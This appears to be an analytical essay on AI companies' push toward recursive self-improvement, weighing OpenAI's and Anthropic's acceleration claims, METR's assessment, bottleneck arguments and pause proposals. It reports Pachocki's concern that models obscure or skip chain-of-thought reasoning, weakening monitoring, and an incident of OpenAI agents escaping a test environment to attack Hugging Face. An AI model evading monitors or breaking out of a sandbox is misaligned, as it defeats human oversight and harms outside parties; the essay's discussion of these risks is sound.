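Other figures came closer to measuring research. In August the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The rise coincided with greater use of Codex, the company's coding agent, but OpenAI pointed out that it also had much more computing power than before. Staff asked fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. These reports are anecdotal, but they are fairly good evidence that agents have taken over a lot of troubleshooting.

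OpenAI then sorted what researchers asked the agents to do into the research group Epoch AI's six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents were doing more of every kind of work in August than in January. They still wrote a lot of research and infrastructure code, and researchers were using them notably more for technical help and for monitoring training runs. High-level planning made up a "minimal fraction" of the text they produced. Measuring by text probably understates planning somewhat, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence and the code for it may take thousands of lines. But OpenAI also wrote that people still set research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up a system.

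OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, excluding cases with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July on both easier and harder tasks. But over the previous six months, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take someone four to eight hours. OpenAI wrote that agents still needed significant steering, especially on more complex tasks.

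The company expected overall research progress to lag behind these numbers, because the work that agents do worst takes up more and more of the researchers' time. It also wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI", and that the benefits of automated research did not necessarily make rapid RSI desirable.

Altman had wanted a target easier to define than AGI. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that it was apparently "RSI day at OpenAI" and that he thought RSI was "their new AGI". He noted that the company hadn't spelled out the abbreviation.

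### OpenAI as its own examiner

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) raised the obvious objection a day later, that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. This is true, but how much it matters depends partly on whether OpenAI changed the goal along the way.

| | Intern, due September 2026 | Researcher, due March 2028 |
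|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Meaningfully speeds up OpenAI's researchers, using a lot of computing power | Delivers larger research projects autonomously |
| March 2026 | Takes on tasks that would take a person a few days | Many agents, like a research lab in a data centre |
| June 2026 | Not mentioned | Increasingly automates research while people steer it |
| September 2026 | Does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days | Works under human supervision on deep learning and alignment |

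Pachocki had given the "few days" standard six months earlier, so OpenAI, to its credit, did not invent it after seeing the results. But the original target was faster research, while the September definition covers only the kinds of task the system can do. The definition also omits the hundreds of thousands of GPUs Altman had mentioned. OpenAI did write that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but it presented this as an impression many of its staff shared and called the measurements consistent with it.

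A bigger weakness is that OpenAI did not specify a success rate for the target or how much human help to allow. A system that completes one in twenty tasks lasting a few days "can" do such tasks, and so can one that completes nine in ten. Needing human help doesn't rule a system out under the definition, and human interns need help too. But the longest tasks for which OpenAI's text gives an intervention rate would take a person four to eight hours, at most one working day. If more than half the successes on those tasks needed an intervention, the share is probably higher for tasks that take several days.

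Gear Live thought the measurements were probably accurate, but pointed out that nobody outside the company could check them. It suggested settling the matter by watching whether better models arrive faster than they used to. That would help but wouldn't be conclusive, because a company can also release better models faster by buying far more chips.

On balance, the claim is believable, mainly because it is modest. OpenAI published several figures that weaken its own case, and it argued that it and other companies should have to report publicly on their progress towards RSI. The work it described is AI-assisted research. Reaching that goal is fairly weak evidence that OpenAI will reach the 2028 target, which also lacks a criterion for success. Kahn took the target to mean a system that could set its own research questions, but OpenAI had not said that. Altman preferred the target to AGI because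 the company would define what it meant, but almost a year later it had not done so in a way anyone could test.

### Pachocki's "An Alien Mind"

On the same day, OpenAI published *An Alien Mind*, a much more worried essay by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki wrote that internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement (RSI), and he was concerned that nobody was prepared for the consequences. He said OpenAI was concentrating on RSI because he believed it was the only way to stay at the frontier of AI research. The company had chosen not to put extra effort into improving its models at mathematics, because RSI and automated alignment research were more urgent. But he stressed that he did not necessarily think greatly accelerating AI research was right for the field as a whole.

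His main technical worry was monitoring. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and OpenAI staff can check these steps for warning signs. The company tries not to reward or punish a model for what the steps contain, so that training gives it no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. In the October 2025 livestream Pachocki had called this approach promising but somewhat fragile. He now wrote that OpenAI could rely on it less and less. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and the company often has to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning at all. This matters for the 2028 target because people can hardly supervise an automated researcher if they can't tell what it is trying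 to do.

Pachocki believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped for two things:

- Voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.
- Those standards would become mandatory, with outside auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce them.

He also wanted increasingly automated research to concentrate on alignment, much as OpenAI's Superalignment team had planned.

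He thought the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was to defend against dangerous AI built by others, for instance by securing computer systems before attackers get to them. Kahn called this circular, since it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. It isn't quite circular, because a defender may need a strong model if an attacker has one. But every company can make the same argument, and then nobody slows down. Pachocki warned that defence must not become an excuse for recklessness. Employees of AI companies wrote in a statement, which Clark printed in his newsletter, that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

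Altman reposted the essay and called it important, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* in The Next Web. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly AI newsletter, thought the essay was very good, but argued in *AI 185 Preference Cascade* that parts of it treated the evidence as much less alarming than it was.

OpenAI had already paused some training on its newest models for two weeks that summer, after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. On 7 August it moved GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released, into more secure research environments after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power it used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59%. The amount for other models rose by 17%, which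 made up for about 85% of the drop because those models were using much more to begin with. By these figures, the total fell by about 2%.

The Next Web considered this the most useful finding in either post, because the company had moved the computing power elsewhere instead of leaving it idle. The August restrictions were meant to secure one model, not to slow the company's research, so the figures don't show that a deliberate slowdown would fail. They do suggest that a slowdown would have to cover all of a company's models, or its total computing power.

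## Objections to the forecasts and to the goal, and the evidence on each

### Bottlenecks and diminishing returns

OpenAI's expectation that its research would speed up less than its agents' work illustrates what computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI does 80 of those days' work ten times faster. The project then takes 28 days, 8 for AI's share and 20 for the rest, which is 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the other 20 days of work would remain, so the project could never go more than five times faster. Those 20 days are a bottleneck, meaning a part of the process that limits the pace of the whole. Amodei's limiting factors, such as slow experiments, are bottlenecks too.

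In the June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that Anthropic's engineers were producing so much more code that reviewing it had become a bottleneck. Anthropic now has Claude review proposed changes as well. By the company's own analysis, Claude's reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

This is also the main reply to the objection, since the fivefold limit holds only while AI's share stays at 80 days. If AI could do 95 of the 100 days' work ten times faster, the project would take 14.5 days and the limit would be twentyfold. So a forecaster has to say which tasks AI will remain unable to do, and for how long. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, studied Anthropic's research for eleven weeks in 2026. It found that no shortage of computing power or data was holding the company back, as Chan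 and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Even without bottlenecks, research might speed up once and then slow down, because ideas get harder to find. Economists measure this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency means how much an AI developer gets out of a given amount of computing power. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes the software four times as efficient, while an r of 0.5 means it takes four times the research to double the efficiency.

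Now suppose that the number of chips is fixed and AI does all the research, so that its research output rises in step with software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but the AI works twice as fast as it did before. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the next ones go as follows:

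| r | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. This quantifies Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that a self-improving AI would either peter out or "go FOOM". But the table shows that if r is only a little above 1, years can pass without dramatic change.

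Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Forethought, the research group that published the paper, later simulated the process with values of r from 0.4 to 3.6 and a median of about 1.2. The second doubling would take 34 months at the low end and about 7 months at the high end. The range therefore includes both progress that slows down and an intelligence explosion.

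Another dispute is over how much the need for chips to run experiments would limit the gains from adding AI researchers. In one simple economic model, labour and computing power matter equally, and ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the progress (the square root of ten). In a stricter model, testing each idea takes a fixed amount of computing power, so extra researchers add nothing once all the chips are in use. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the question in 2025 with data from four AI companies. One version of their model implied that labour can substitute for computing power, but a version that accounted for the growing size of leading AI models implied that it can't.

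Eth and Davidson answered that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. That seems right for small experiments, but less so for ideas that need testing in a model as large as the best current ones.

### Gradual progress and research taste

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion at all. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they objected to treating AI as something like a separate species. They compared it to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades because people and organisations had to adapt. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they contrasted this view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research leads to superintelligence within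 a few years. They thought it was hard to find a middle ground between the two.

Slow adoption in the wider economy is a weak argument about AI companies, because they adopt their own tools at once. Narayanan addressed AI research more directly in a later note about an Anthropic chart of how far AI had automated the company's tasks. He argued that a company can delegate a task without fully automating it, and can automate every task without automating the whole process. He also argued that automating the process might not speed up progress, and that faster progress might not lead to an intelligence explosion.

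He cited software engineering as a precedent. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers. They release software moderately faster, and it is unclear how much their users have benefited. He expected a similar result in AI research, with people still doing the work between tasks, which nobody can specify well enough to hand over to AI. He also worried that researchers who all consult similar models would end up with similar ideas.

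Part of that work is research taste, the ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. Wolf had made a related objection, that AI can't pose new questions. Narayanan's group found that AI agents doing open-ended research lacked creativity and judgement, but he left this out of his argument because developers might soon fix these weaknesses.

Anthropic's June report is the most detailed reply from a company. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code and not its quality. Both figures are consistent with Narayanan's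 objection that more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress.

A second piece of evidence comes closer to research. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing power. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves.

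This is impressive, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-sized models. Like AlphaEvolve, the agents were trying to raise a numerical score. The result is good evidence about their ability to search for a solution, but it provides little evidence about their judgment of which problems are worth solving.

Anthropic tested judgement more directly, using past sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude. It picked 129 moments just before a researcher took an unproductive detour, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos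 Preview in April 2026.

However, Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had done badly. It ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time. Pooling the two sets would give Mythos Preview a win rate of roughly 42%, though neither set is a representative sample of a researcher's day-to-day decisions. The rise from 51% to 64% is more useful because it compares models on the same moments. It suggests that the models' taste is improving, but the 20% result suggests that they were still well behind the best human decisions.

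Favaro and Clark also argued, as Clark had in May, that most progress doesn't depend on taste. They said acceleration would still compound even if people spent their time on the few per cent of the work that sets direction. That doesn't quite follow. If people always had to do 5% of the work, Amdahl's law would limit the gain to twentyfold. That is enormous, but the gains would keep compounding only if the human share kept shrinking or each person's decisions got better. Anthropic thought it was probably heading for a future in which people still set directions and judge results. On that point it is closer to Narayanan than the word "recursive" suggests, and they disagree mainly about speed.

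### Whether the speedups are real

People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers, who did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, some with AI tools and some without. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster. It made them 19% slower, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025, and the slowdown no longer holds. By February 2026 METR had newer data showing that programmers worked at 1.04 to 1.2 times their normal speed with AI. METR thought this range was too low, because people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part.

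Self-reports of productivity are still unreliable. In March 2026, the median respondent among 130 Anthropic research staff estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower and cited METR's work. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and its framing.

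The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

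The main public evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's version has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval from METR of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would inflate the rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

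METR then guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause, but it could not publish its main reasons for crediting AI. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and, as METR disclosed, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. In its favour, METR took no payment and openly criticised the redactions.

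Public tests also show that models are improving quickly, but they don't show how much faster the models make a laboratory's research. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, all three mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models are quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. METR also estimates the length of task, in human working time, that models can complete half the time. Anthropic reported that by June this length was doubling roughly every four months instead of every seven.

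The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, used METR's findings to estimate that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI adds about 0.7. Three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4% under even the project's most aggressive model. The forecasters all now expected an AI that could replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

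The estimate adds no new measurement to METR's, so the two are not independent evidence. The forecast moved this far because of one heavily redacted report, so it could move back.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the effect on researchers must be much larger than twofold, because labour is only one input to better software and software is only one input to progress. Using the square-root rule for labour and experiments, she calculated that researchers' work would have to go four to nine times faster to double overall progress, and perhaps ten times faster to sustain that pace as ideas ran out. Anthropic staff reported a speedup of about twelve times, which roughly matches her calculation, but self-reports of this kind misled programmers in 2025.

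Anthropic also had a financial interest in impressing investors. Fortune (2026) noted that the company, then valued at almost $1 trillion, published its June warning while preparing to go public. When METR's report came out in November, the share sale was planned for later that month. A company that says its product may soon build its own successor is also telling investors that the product is very powerful. *RSI Is the New AGI* quoted the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw "some marketing" in the June report along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

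The suspicion is a good reason to want outside measurements, but it isn't evidence that a figure is wrong. At least one report had the opposite error. METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with internal data and found that the public version understated the acceleration, Chan and Huamani reported. Talk of losing control of AI may also frighten investors and invite regulation. The incentive is more worrying where Anthropic controls what outsiders see, and METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

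### Whether anyone should build it

If the speedups are real, the case against the goal gets stronger. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that developers grow AI systems through training and don't design the systems' goals. They concluded that a superintelligence would probably have goals nobody intended, and that people would get no second chance if it acted on them. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence.

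The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed it. The statement did not mention automated AI research, but the AI companies expect such research to be a fast route to superintelligence.

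The companies have formally replied with thresholds in their safety frameworks, the policies that tie a model's abilities to the precautions it requires. According to Cotra, one threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. OpenAI's April 2025 framework required a much larger speedup for its highest threshold, a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months.

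A threshold like this is weak because the company itself measures whether it has been crossed. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, it put the central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of that report's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra thought Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration by November. In its share-sale filing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently" do so.

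The companies also hope that AI will do much of the alignment research, as OpenAI's Superalignment team had planned. Claude's 97% result is some evidence for this, since supervising a stronger model is a central problem in alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares argued against the general plan, saying that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, while a weaker one would not be capable enough. This argument seems too simple, because people can check some work that they could not have produced, and a trustworthy but limited AI could still be useful. But it is strong for the parts of alignment where results can't be scored and a plausible wrong answer is hard to spot.

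In Anthropic's remaining reply, Favaro and Clark wrote in June that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. They expected Anthropic to do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same. They argued that a pause by one company would mostly change which company was ahead, and that a useful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in different countries to agree on what starts it, what ends it and who decides. They admitted that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that past arms-control regimes took decades to build.

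Amodei went further in September and urged the industry to slow down, as Pachocki had a few days earlier. METR was then working in Anthropic's offices and soon reported that the company's pace had doubled. Each company can fairly say that it shouldn't stop alone, so a slowdown depends on whether outsiders can verify how a lab uses its chips. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.
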